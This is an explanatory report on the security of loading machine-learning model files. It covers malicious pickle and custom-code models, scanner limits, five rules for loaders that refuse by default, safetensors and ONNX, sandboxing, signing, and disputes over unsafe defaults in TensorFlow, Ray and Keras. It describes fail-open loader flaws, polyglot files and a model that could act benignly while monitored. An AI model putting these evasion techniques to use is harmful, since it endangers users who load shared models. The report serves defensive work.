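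The new labels are defensible for a tool that looks for damage, because printing a message does no damage. But a file that prints a message through eval still runs code chosen by its author, and a user might well want to know that before downloading the author's next version. One of the other relabelled models tried to run a script that happened to be missing. RE-MOAT's perfect score is therefore for detecting damage, which is a narrower task than the one the other tools were built for.

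On a laptop without a graphics processor, preparing a file took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing took up to 3.2 seconds more. Adding a new framework would take an experienced analyst one or two working days. A hub would also have to actually load every upload, on machines isolated well enough to contain malicious files. Hugging Face's dataset workers needed the same kind of isolation, and it failed in July 2026.

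An attacker who knows about the monitoring could try to write a model that does nothing malicious while it is being monitored. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, though the researchers knew of no models that do it. RE-MOAT runs only on Linux, so they left out of the comparison three malicious models whose attacks work only on Windows.

A model can also crash before doing anything suspicious if it needs a library that the scanner's machine doesn't have. RE-MOAT could not classify 10,815 of the 88,789 files from the Hub (12%) for this reason. The researchers excluded those files from the results instead of counting them as harmless.

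## How to build loaders that refuse by default, and what it costs

Scanners only produce warnings, so a malicious file they miss still reaches the user's loader. Many known loader flaws come from breaking one of five rules.

| | Rule | Failure it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check permission in the function that imports the code | The check and the import use different data | Diffusers imported a file its check had not considered |
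| 2 | Carry one user decision through every nested call | An inner function uses a setting of its own | vLLM passed a fixed True; Keras didn't pass safe_mode to its HDF5 loader |
| 3 | Never read a permission from the model's own files | The attacker grants the permission | LightGlue's configuration allowed remote code |
| 4 | Stop with an error if a protection doesn't apply | Loading continues without the protection | Stanza retried rejected files without restriction |
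| 5 | Choose the exact revision before checking it | The repository changes after the check | Diffusers downloaded the newest version twice |

Putting the check next to the import applies an old principle, "complete mediation", listed by Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975, which requires a check on every access to every object. In a model loader, the accesses that matter are those through which a stranger's file can cause code to run. These include importing a Python file, looking up a function named in a JSON description, rendering a template and executing a pickle instruction. Each needs its own check, so a library with fewer such operations is easier to secure.

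### An unsafe loader, rewritten

This loader breaks all five rules:

```text
load(repo, allow_code = False):
    config = download(repo, "config.json")
    if config.code_file and not allow_code:
        stop with an error

    files = download(repo, all files)
    config = read(files, "config.json")
    if config.code_file:
        model = import(files, config.code_file)
    else:
        model = built_in_model(config)

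    model.tokenizer = load_tokenizer(files, allow_code = True)
    if config.inner_model:
        model.inner = load(config.inner_model, config.allow_code)

    try:
        model.weights = read_restricted(files)
    if that fails:
        model.weights = read_unrestricted(files)
    return model
```

This loader fails open in several places that a reviewer could easily miss, because remote code is off by default and the check at the top works. The second download can bring a newer configuration than the one the loader checked, and the loader doesn't check it again before the import. The tokenizer is always allowed to run code, and the inner model is allowed to whenever the configuration permits it. If the restricted reader rejects a weights file, the loader passes the file to the unrestricted reader.

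The rewritten version replaces the yes-or-no setting with a table called `approved`, which pairs each repository whose code the user has accepted with the exact commit they read.

```text
load(repo, approved = empty table):
    commit = approved[repo], or newest_commit(repo) if none    # rule 5
    files = download(repo, commit)
    config = read(files, "config.json")
    if config.code_file:
        model = import_code(repo, commit, files,
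                            config.code_file, approved)
    else:
        model = built_in_model(config)

    model.tokenizer = load_tokenizer(repo, commit, files,
                                     approved)                 # rule 2
    if config.inner_model:
        model.inner = load(config.inner_model, approved)       # rules 2, 3

    model.weights = read_restricted(files)                     # rule 4
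    return model

import_code(repo, commit, files, name, approved):
    if approved[repo] is not commit:                           # rule 1
        stop with an error
    return import(files, name)
```

Every part of the program that needs downloaded code, including load_tokenizer, has to get it through import_code. If a developer forgets to pass the table on, the inner function gets an empty one and refuses. A user who had given permission then sees an error and reports it.

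A plain True would also work with these rules, but it would permit too much, because permission for one model would extend to any other repository named in its configuration. With the table, the inner model's repository needs its own entry, and a developer can't permit everything by writing a single value into the code.

The rewritten loader still runs approved code with all the user's privileges, and that code can download more code. The loader also relies on built_in_model to limit what a configuration can name, and on the restricted reader to have no memory-safety flaws. The protection makes more work for users, who have to read the code of unusual models and approve a new commit to get the author's later bug fixes. People with old weights files need a separate conversion tool.

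### Safetensors

For weights, a loader can avoid questions of permission by accepting only data-only files. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's main library, describes a file with three parts. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header, N. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. This header describes a tiny layer:

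```json
{
  "weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
  "bias": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [3], "data_offsets": [24, 36]}
}
```

F32 means each number takes 4 bytes. The weight array has 2 × 3 = 6 numbers, so it needs 24 bytes and occupies positions 0 to 24 of the data. The bias array has 3 numbers and occupies the next 12 bytes. A loader can use arithmetic to check that each range matches its array's shape, that the ranges follow one another without gaps or overlaps, and that the whole file is exactly 8 + N + 36 bytes long. The library also rejects headers over 100 MB, so an attacker can't tie up a machine with an enormous one.

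Early versions of the library did not do all of this arithmetic correctly. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit by the security company Trail of Bits for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023 and found ten problems, three of medium severity and none of high severity. The library didn't check the ranges against the amount of data in the file, and its size calculations could overflow, which means that a result too large for its variable wraps round to a wrong value.

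PyTorch's restricted pickle loader later had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which could corrupt memory. The auditors expected crashes rather than memory corruption in safetensors, because the library is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and used none of Rust's unsafe features.

The missing check also allowed polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. An attacker could append a second model in another format, so a scanner might inspect one model while the user loaded the other. The current rule against gaps in the data prevents this.

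EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That holds for the library, but the auditors also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, and a two-week audit is limited evidence of safety. The format's simplicity is a better reason for confidence. Hugging Face says the library has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, in a comparison that its author calls "probably biased".

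Loaders have much more to check when a format describes a program. OSTIF, a non-profit that organises audits of open-source software, reports that a 2026 audit by Trail of Bits found 42 security problems, eight of them high-severity, in ExecuTorch, PyTorch's software for running models on phones and other small devices. The audit covered the software that runs the models as well as the file reader, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

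Safetensors often saves time compared with pickle, and any slowdown is small. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) compares the two formats on 11 models. Safetensors read every checkpoint faster, by a factor of 1.24 to 1.87, and saved 6.28 seconds on the largest, an 18 GiB file. Pickle was faster at writing checkpoints of about 1 GiB or more, by a factor of 1.26 to 1.51. A published model is written once and read many times, so safetensors is the better choice for sharing. A team that saves large checkpoints throughout training has a reason to prefer pickle, and it also has more reason to trust those files because it made them.

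The larger drawback of a data-only format is that it can't store the model's design, which must come from a library or custom code. As Unit 42 found with Hydra, the libraries used with a data-only file can still be unsafe.

Safetensors is now widely used. According to *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted version of the format, Transformers and vLLM support safetensors natively. In *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026), Hugging Face described it as the default format for distributing models on the Hub. The company handed the project to the foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, and the two teams are working on using safetensors within PyTorch.

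Pickle is still in use, though. *DITTO* reports that 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, or 9.3%, contained pickle-based models. The most popular of those models, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues' figure for March 2025 was 44.9%. The difference suggests that people publishing new models mostly avoid pickle, but it doesn't measure one year's progress, because the earlier figure included older repositories.

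### ONNX

An ONNX file can describe a whole model, including its design, without naming any Python code. It contains a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication and addition, and the numbers they use. The program that runs the model has its own implementation of each operator. If a file names an operator the program doesn't have, loading fails, so an attacker can only combine operations that the program's developers wrote for models.

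External libraries with extra operators weaken that protection, and the standard operators may still have flaws. ONNX's storage format, protobuf, can't hold more than 2 GB in one file, so larger models keep their arrays in separate files and refer to them by path. A loader also has to reject paths that lead outside the model's folder, or it will have the same problem as HDF5's external storage.

Converting a model to ONNX makes it difficult to train further, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that this matters less for large language models, because few users can afford to train them. A restricted format therefore causes the least inconvenience for the models that most people now download.

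### Removing dataset scripts

Hugging Face took a more drastic approach with `datasets`, its library for downloading and preparing data. A dataset's author could include a loading script, a Python program that fetched the raw files and converted them into a table. As with custom models, users had to set `trust_remote_code` to run it. Hugging Face had already disabled website previews of datasets with scripts because, according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, "some people were abusing it".

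Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed both loading scripts and the trust_remote_code setting. The library now raises an error if it finds a script. Because the library no longer runs these scripts, none of its functions can drop a user's refusal to run them.

The change broke ordinary code. Many tutorials use CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for teaching programs to find names in text. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user gets the message "Dataset scripts are no longer supported, but found conll2003.py". The person who started *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)* had the same problem with a single line of code. By July 20, people were reporting similar failures on Hugging Face's issue tracker, including a newcomer following a speech-recognition tutorial.

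Some advice to users was to load a script-free copy of CoNLL-2003, published by the developer who had removed script support. The other advice, in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, was to install a version of the library older than 4.0, which restores script support for every dataset on the installation and gives up any later security fixes.

Somebody has to convert each remaining dataset to a format without a script. In September 2025, a user asked for such a version of BIGPATENT, a collection of patent texts. Someone replied on Hugging Face's tracker with a proposed change to the dataset and hoped that its owners would accept it soon. If a dataset's owners no longer maintain it, it can stay unusable for people on the current version of the library.

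Removing scripts also left in place the other features that read a stranger's dataset. The intruder at Hugging Face used two of those features in July 2026, a year after the removal.

### Isolation

Some people have to load files they don't trust, for instance to convert old models or process uploads. They can't rule out that a file will run code, but they can limit what that code can reach. An ordinary program first downloads the model without loading it. A second program then loads it in a container that can read the downloaded files but has no access tokens, home folder, or network connection. The second program can run the model there or save the weights to a safetensors file for use elsewhere.

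*DITTO* tried loading certain PyTorch files in an isolated container to find out whether they really used pickle. Even security tools need this isolation. The safetensors converter, for example, had to load a PyTorch file with torch.load before converting it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes how the security company HiddenLayer showed in February 2024 that an attacker could use this step to hijack Hugging Face's public conversion service. The service had an account that proposed changes to other people's repositories, so the damage could have spread well beyond the attacker's own model.

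Containers share the host's operating system, so a flaw in it can let code escape the container. A virtual machine gives stronger separation but takes longer to start and makes graphics processors harder to use. The intruder at Hugging Face got from a container to its host machine.

For a public service, removing secrets matters more than blocking the network. The service has to send results to its users, and at Hugging Face the stolen data left in those results. On a laptop, blocking the network helps more, although some legitimate custom models will then fail because their code downloads additional files.

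### Signing

A signature helps a user check whether a model has changed since a known party approved it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, maintains a standard for signing models. The signer's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks that the signature belongs to the expected signer.

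If the signature check succeeds, the files are the ones the signer approved. The check would detect weights replaced by someone who stole a password for the hub, unless the thief could also sign as the author. It would also detect an altered copy of a popular model uploaded elsewhere under the original author's name. But it doesn't test what the files do, so it would still succeed if a malicious author signed a malicious model, or if an honest author signed a model without noticing that someone had tampered with the training code.

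A commit identifier already lets a user confirm that they have the same version as before. A signature also lets them accept a new version from the same author without trusting the hub that delivered it.

Signing can also fail open. If the loader accepts unsigned models, an attacker can leave the signature out, much as they can leave out a safetensors file to make Transformers 4 use pickle. If it accepts any valid signature, the attacker can sign with their own key. So the user has to name the expected signer, and the loader must not take that name from the repository. Signing also requires the signer to protect a key or an account, and the user's machine to read every byte of the model before loading it, which takes time with very large files.

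### Whether users switch strict defaults off

Maintainers often object that strict defaults break research code and that users respond by turning them off. There is evidence for both objections. Restricted loaders rejected many harmless models in Kellas and colleagues' tests. Flair and Stanza both bypassed PyTorch's restriction, and people on Hugging Face's forum similarly recommended going back to an old version of the `datasets` library.

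The move to safetensors better shows how developers behave when the safer option breaks less. Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated the format and were still active in 2024. They found 418 changes that added safetensors files, 95.7% of which came from the automatic converter. Of the repositories that used the converter, 98.7% also kept their old PyTorch files, so old programs still worked but the pickle files remained available.

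Anyone could use the converter to propose a safetensors version of a public model, and 35,094 repositories received such proposals. The owners accepted only 13.9% of them and left 83.5% open. Casey and colleagues suggest that owners may have been hesitant or lacked trust, and some did report corrupted files or worse results after conversion. But only 27 proposals had a discussion with at least two comments from people, so most owners gave no reason. Many had probably abandoned their repositories or never seen the proposal. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

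One developer told another that safetensors was useful more for its faster loading than for its security. This suggests that maintainers can get people to adopt a safer format without persuading them to care about security. They can't rely on this for restrictions such as PyTorch's, which offer users no other benefit.

A protection that is on by default still helps when some users turn it off. Someone who passes `weights_only=False` to PyTorch is in the same position as everyone was under the old default, while people whose files load normally keep the protection. The outcome is worse than before only if the opt-out the maintainers provide also removes other protections.

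| Strict change | Narrow way back | Broad way back |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch restricts torch.load | Approve one function or class | Turn the restriction off wherever the code doesn't set it |
| Diffusers checks every import of custom code | Allow code for one load, at a fixed commit | Always pass trust_remote_code=True |
| Datasets drops loading scripts | Use a converted copy of one dataset | Install an old version of the library |

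The narrow option has to be at least as easy to find as the broad one. PyTorch's maintainers could list it first in their error message without breaking any files. For datasets, the narrow option exists only if someone has already made a converted copy, so Hugging Face could have reduced downgrades by converting the datasets used in popular tutorials before releasing version 4.0.

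## Why unsafe defaults persist and who is held responsible

Permissive defaults are slow to change partly because users complain when a file won't load but rarely notice a missing check. Many maintainers also deny that a permissive default is a fault, because they think anyone who loads a stranger's model has chosen to run whatever code it contains.

### The case that models are programs

TensorFlow's developers state in their security policy that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and they advise anyone who must use one to run it in a sandbox. They count a flaw as a vulnerability only if it arises in a use they have described as safe. If an untrusted model takes over someone's computer, that does not count as a vulnerability in TensorFlow, because the developers discouraged that use. Even memory corruption in an operation counts only if an attacker can exploit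 it through a benign, production-quality model.

The same rule covers TensorFlow's server for distributed computing, which accepts connections from anywhere and executes the graphs it receives without checks. But under the policy, the developers consider it safe to process untrusted files in several formats, including PNG images and WAV audio, so a bug that let a PNG file run code would count as a vulnerability.

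Apache Spark is a system for processing large datasets across many computers. Its developers write in *Spark ML Model Security* that responsibility "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization". They expect users to verify where a model came from, check its hash or signature, and run it in isolation.

The argument that models are programs is sound for formats that store programs, but not all model formats do. Spark's developers go too far when they say the principle applies equally to scikit-learn, PyTorch and other frameworks. A safetensors file contains no code, and neither does an XGBoost model saved as JSON. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises model makers to consider a safe file format before they start, or to convert a finished model before sharing it. That advice makes sense only if some models are not programs. Whether a model is a program depends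 largely on its format, which the framework's developers and the model's author chose. The user who supposedly accepts the risk may have had no other way to get the weights.

Users also have to know about the policy. TensorFlow's warning is in a file in its source code repository, and someone following a tutorial has no reason to open it. CERT/CC distinguishes a project's explicit security policy, which its developers write down, from the implicit policy that users assume. A user may assume, for example, that a model only computes predictions and won't contact other machines. CERT/CC asks developers and distributors to make both the written policy and the software match such assumptions as far as possible. TensorFlow's developers instead expect users to adjust their assumptions to fit the policy.

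### Settings as promises

Users have more reason to assume they are protected when developers offer a setting called safe_mode. After Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras did not apply this setting to HDF5 files, Google's security team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team conceded that safe_mode was "maybe a poor name" and told the researchers not to rely on it for that level of protection. It added that it didn't speak for the Keras maintainers, who later fixed the flaw. Google then issued a CVE number, recording as a vulnerability a flaw that its own security team had declined to handle.

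Even if Google's team is right about the difficulty, and the maintainers may be unable to keep their promise of safety, they had already made it through the setting's name, documentation and default value. In April 2026, INCIBE's entry for CVE-2026-1462 still described the flaw as bypassing "the security guarantees" of safe mode. Digregorio and colleagues would prefer that developers describe such settings as hardening against known attacks, since no setting makes a stranger's model safe to load.

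### Missing and broken protections

The two sides are often arguing about different cases. A protection is missing if the maintainers never offered it, and broken if they offered it but it doesn't work.

| Case | What the maintainers offered | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow runs the program in an untrusted SavedModel | A warning and advice to use a sandbox | Missing |
| Ray accepted jobs without a password | A warning to isolate the cluster | Missing |
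| A Keras model file could turn safe mode off | A setting, on by default, to block embedded code | Broken |
| Transformers ran a stranger's kernel with trust_remote_code off | A setting to refuse remote code | Broken |

"Models are code" is a reasonable answer to complaints about a missing protection, at least from users who could have known it was missing, but not to complaints about a broken one. When Transformers ran a stranger's code despite being passed `trust_remote_code=False`, the user had explicitly refused that risk.

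The researchers' argument about promises doesn't apply to TensorFlow's SavedModel, because its developers never promised that it was safe and warned that it was dangerous. Critics of that default need a different argument, such as that the developers can foresee the harm and prevent it with less effort than millions of users can.

Some cases are harder to classify. The Keras documentation did not promise protection for HDF5 files, but `load_model` still accepted the `safe_mode` setting for them without a warning or error.

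PyTorch's developers added memory corruption to the documented limits of weights_only in October 2025, and three months later they closed Cherny's report as out of scope. Maintainers can thus edit the documentation to reclassify a flaw in a protection as a risk it does not cover. This is fair to people who choose the setting afterwards and read the new text, but it does not help those who relied on the old text.

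### Ray's dispute

The longest argument over a missing protection concerns Ray, a framework that runs Python jobs on a cluster. In November 2023, security researchers published five CVEs for it. Anyscale, which develops Ray, replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them but regarded them as bugs, not vulnerabilities. One of the four let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard. Anyone who could send that request could already use the dashboard to run the same code, so the bug gave an attacker no new ability. This reasoning is correct if the security boundary lies outside the cluster, where Anyscale puts it.

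The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the lack of authentication itself. Anyscale considered it neither a vulnerability nor a bug. The company had not added authentication because it feared that users would trust a "facade of security" and neglect to isolate their clusters. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a future release.

Attackers were using exposed Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency by 2024, but Ray didn't add token authentication until November 2025. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that when the feature is on, each request must carry a secret token shared by the whole cluster. The post calls the feature "opt-out", but it was opt-in in version 2.52.0, where it stayed off until the operator set an environment variable.

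Five days after the announcement, the security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE for that default, but withdrew it on December 2 at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that the new number conflicted with CVE-2023-48022 and did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The second reason has wider consequences, because a vendor that documents an unsafe default clearly enough can apparently keep it out of the vulnerability records. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* still lists the older number, labeled "Disputed", with a note of the vendor's position. An operator who filters out disputed entries would miss it, even though attackers have exploited it.

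Ray's developers have since turned authentication on by default, for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61, according to Ray's documentation as of November 2026. Version 2.59 still fails open in one case. If an operator starts a cluster's main node from the command line and has no token, Ray prints a warning and starts without authentication. If the operator has explicitly asked for authentication, the same command stops with an error.

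Ray's developers have not changed their view of who is responsible. Ray's *Security* still tells users to enforce isolation outside the cluster, makes the organisations that provide the computers responsible for a controlled network, and treats authentication as only an additional layer. Maintainers can therefore deny that an unsafe default is a "vulnerability" and still change it, so the dispute over the word matters less to users than when the change is released.

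### What users believe about these settings

The survey by Digregorio and colleagues provides some evidence on whether people develop the false sense of security that Anyscale feared. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the researchers analysed the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three of these worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and eleven in related fields. Without being told that the survey was about security, participants rated their comfort with each of four short loading scripts from 1 to 10 and explained any discomfort.

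| Script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

The rises in comfort with Keras and PyTorch are both unlikely to be due to chance. A test comparing each person's two answers gave effect sizes of 0.87 for Keras and 0.42 for PyTorch, where 1 is the maximum. Of the eight people who still worried about Keras with safe mode on, four were cybersecurity specialists. The other five specialists did not worry about code execution, so expertise helped less than one might hope.

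When the scripts had the protection off, sixteen more participants worried about Keras's safe_mode=False than about PyTorch's weights_only=False, although the PyTorch setting allows unrestricted pickle and is at least as dangerous. Turning off something called "safe" seems to alarm people, while "weights_only" sounds like a choice about file contents. If the Keras maintainers renamed safe_mode to avoid overstating its protection, they might lose a useful warning. The names may not explain the whole difference, though, because the researchers told participants that with weights_only=True they would have to get the model's code separately, which some may have seen as a new risk.

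The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, and describe the results as indicative rather than representative. The survey also measured how participants felt about settings they could see in the script, but someone who relies on a default doesn't see the setting and may have no view about it.

These results are reasonable evidence that users take a name like "safe mode" as a promise. They also give Anyscale's worry some support, since a protection with known gaps made people much more comfortable. But the survey doesn't show whether comfortable people take fewer precautions, which is what Anyscale feared. The attacks on exposed Ray clusters are stronger evidence that leaving the protection out did harm.

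### Old versions stay in use

A safer default protects only people who install the version that contains it. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads of Keras from March 5 to March 26, 2025, the three weeks in which 3.9.0, with its important security fixes, was the newest version. It was the most downloaded. Versions 2.15.0 and 2.13.1, both from 2023, came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. No other version in the 3.x series reached 500,000.

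Many Keras 2.x users probably had practical reasons not to upgrade. Moving to Keras 3 is a major upgrade, and CERT/CC warns that upgrading Keras may require upgrading other packages. Researchers also keep old versions so that others can reproduce their results. People who stay on an old version don't get new defaults, which is an argument for also adding fixes to old series, as the Keras maintainers did for 3.12.

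Pluto Security reports larger numbers for CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers that let a configuration file run code despite trust_remote_code=False. People and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the 27 weeks around the exposure. Downloads of fixed versions overtook downloads of vulnerable ones in the week of April 5, 32 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total.

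These figures don't measure the number of victims, or even the number of computers with the package installed. Many companies rebuild their software automatically and download the same package each time, so one team can account for hundreds of downloads. Conversely, a company that keeps its own copy may download a package once and install it on many machines. A vulnerable installation also does no harm until somebody loads a model that exploits the flaw.

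The attack also required the optional kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, or one for every 136 downloads of a vulnerable Transformers version. The ratio is rough, since the two packages' downloads may not come from the same machines in the same proportions, but it suggests that only a small fraction of the 232 million Transformers downloads led to an exploitable installation.

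Pluto Security replies that the restriction "concentrated rather than reduced" the risk, because the package is standard on the GPU servers that hold valuable credentials. The point about valuable machines is plausible, but Pluto Security's claim that every GPU-accelerated setup for running models has the package by default is hard to reconcile with so few downloads. Its better argument is that weekly downloads of kernels rose from about 30,000 to 270,000 during the exposure, so the flaw would have become more dangerous if nobody had found it.

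The vulnerable versions made up roughly 35% of Transformers downloads in the period. Since the fix came only at the end, most of the rest must have been versions from before August 2025, which didn't contain the faulty code. People who were slow to upgrade were therefore safer from this flaw. Old versions lack the fixes for other flaws, though, so this is no reason to keep them in general.

Users had little warning that the fix was urgent. Hugging Face released it about ten days after the report, but mentioned it only in a release note on kernels, among ordinary bug fixes and without a severity. The CVE appeared 81 days after the fix. Pluto Security blames this delay for the slow upgrades. This is probably partly right, since many organisations rely on CVE records to decide what to patch first. But Pluto Security's count ends at about the time the CVE came out, so it can't be used to estimate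 how much an earlier warning would have helped.

### Government-backed advice

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sponsored CERT/CC's April 2024 note on Keras, which advises everyone involved in sharing a model.

| Group | Advice |
|---|---|
| Framework developers | Avoid general-purpose serialisation such as pickle; restrict any embedded code |
| Model hubs | Prefer safe formats; scan for unsafe features, then block or flag the models |
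| Model authors | Avoid features that need unsafe loading; prefer formats that can't contain code |
| Users | Use models from trusted sources; check their behaviour before deployment |

The note's advice to users resembles TensorFlow's, but it is one of several duties in the note. It is also the hardest to follow, because few users can check a model's behaviour thoroughly. The note has no legal force and is now more than two and a half years old. Because of later bypasses, its advice to upgrade to Keras 2.13 and keep safe mode on is no longer sufficient.

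### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will soon require manufacturers to supply products with "a secure by default configuration", where their risk assessment makes this applicable. The Act covers hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Manufacturers can agree to a different configuration only with a business customer, for a tailor-made product.

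A separate clause forbids known exploitable vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer who persuades the CVE programme that an open default isn't a vulnerability would still have to show that the default is secure. A warning doesn't seem to be enough either. Manufacturers must tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks, but they must do this in addition to making the defaults secure. A company that sold a product with an unauthenticated Ray cluster inside could hardly rely on a line in the manual about firewalls. No regulator or court has applied the clause on defaults to a model loader, because it isn't in force yet.

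| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Most other duties, including secure defaults |

The first warning is due within 24 hours, as Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains, and the reporting duty also covers products already on the market. The EU's reporting platform opened on the day the duty began, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide. The duty to provide secure defaults is narrower because it applies to products that reached the market before December 11, 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

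Most of the software in the earlier examples is open source, for which the Act has special rules. If the developers don't make money from it, supplying it isn't a commercial activity and they have none of a manufacturer's duties. People who contribute code to someone else's project have none either. The Act also creates a category called open-source software stewards, for organisations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. Some foundations are stewards, probably including the one that hosts PyTorch. Stewards have no duty to make defaults secure. According to the European Commission's summary of the rules, they must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities, but can't be fined for infringements.

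That duty falls on a company that builds the framework into a commercial product. The company can't pass it on to volunteers, so it must change an unsafe default itself or persuade the maintainers to change it. This seems fair, since the company earns money from the product and knows where customers will use it. But people who download the framework directly, such as students, still get whatever default the maintainers choose.

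Companies that give software away and sell something related are harder to classify. Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, supply can be commercial if a manufacturer intends to make money from other services through the software. This could matter for Hugging Face, which distributes Transformers for free and sells services around its hub. The European Commission adopted guidance on July 27, 2026 that covers open-source software, among other subjects, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it isn't legally binding.

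If Hugging Face counts as the manufacturer of Transformers, the Act would also affect how it announces fixes. From December 2027, manufacturers must publicly describe a flaw, its severity and the affected versions once a security update is available. They may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, but only in justified cases. A single line in the release notes, followed by a CVE 81 days later, would be hard to defend under that rule.
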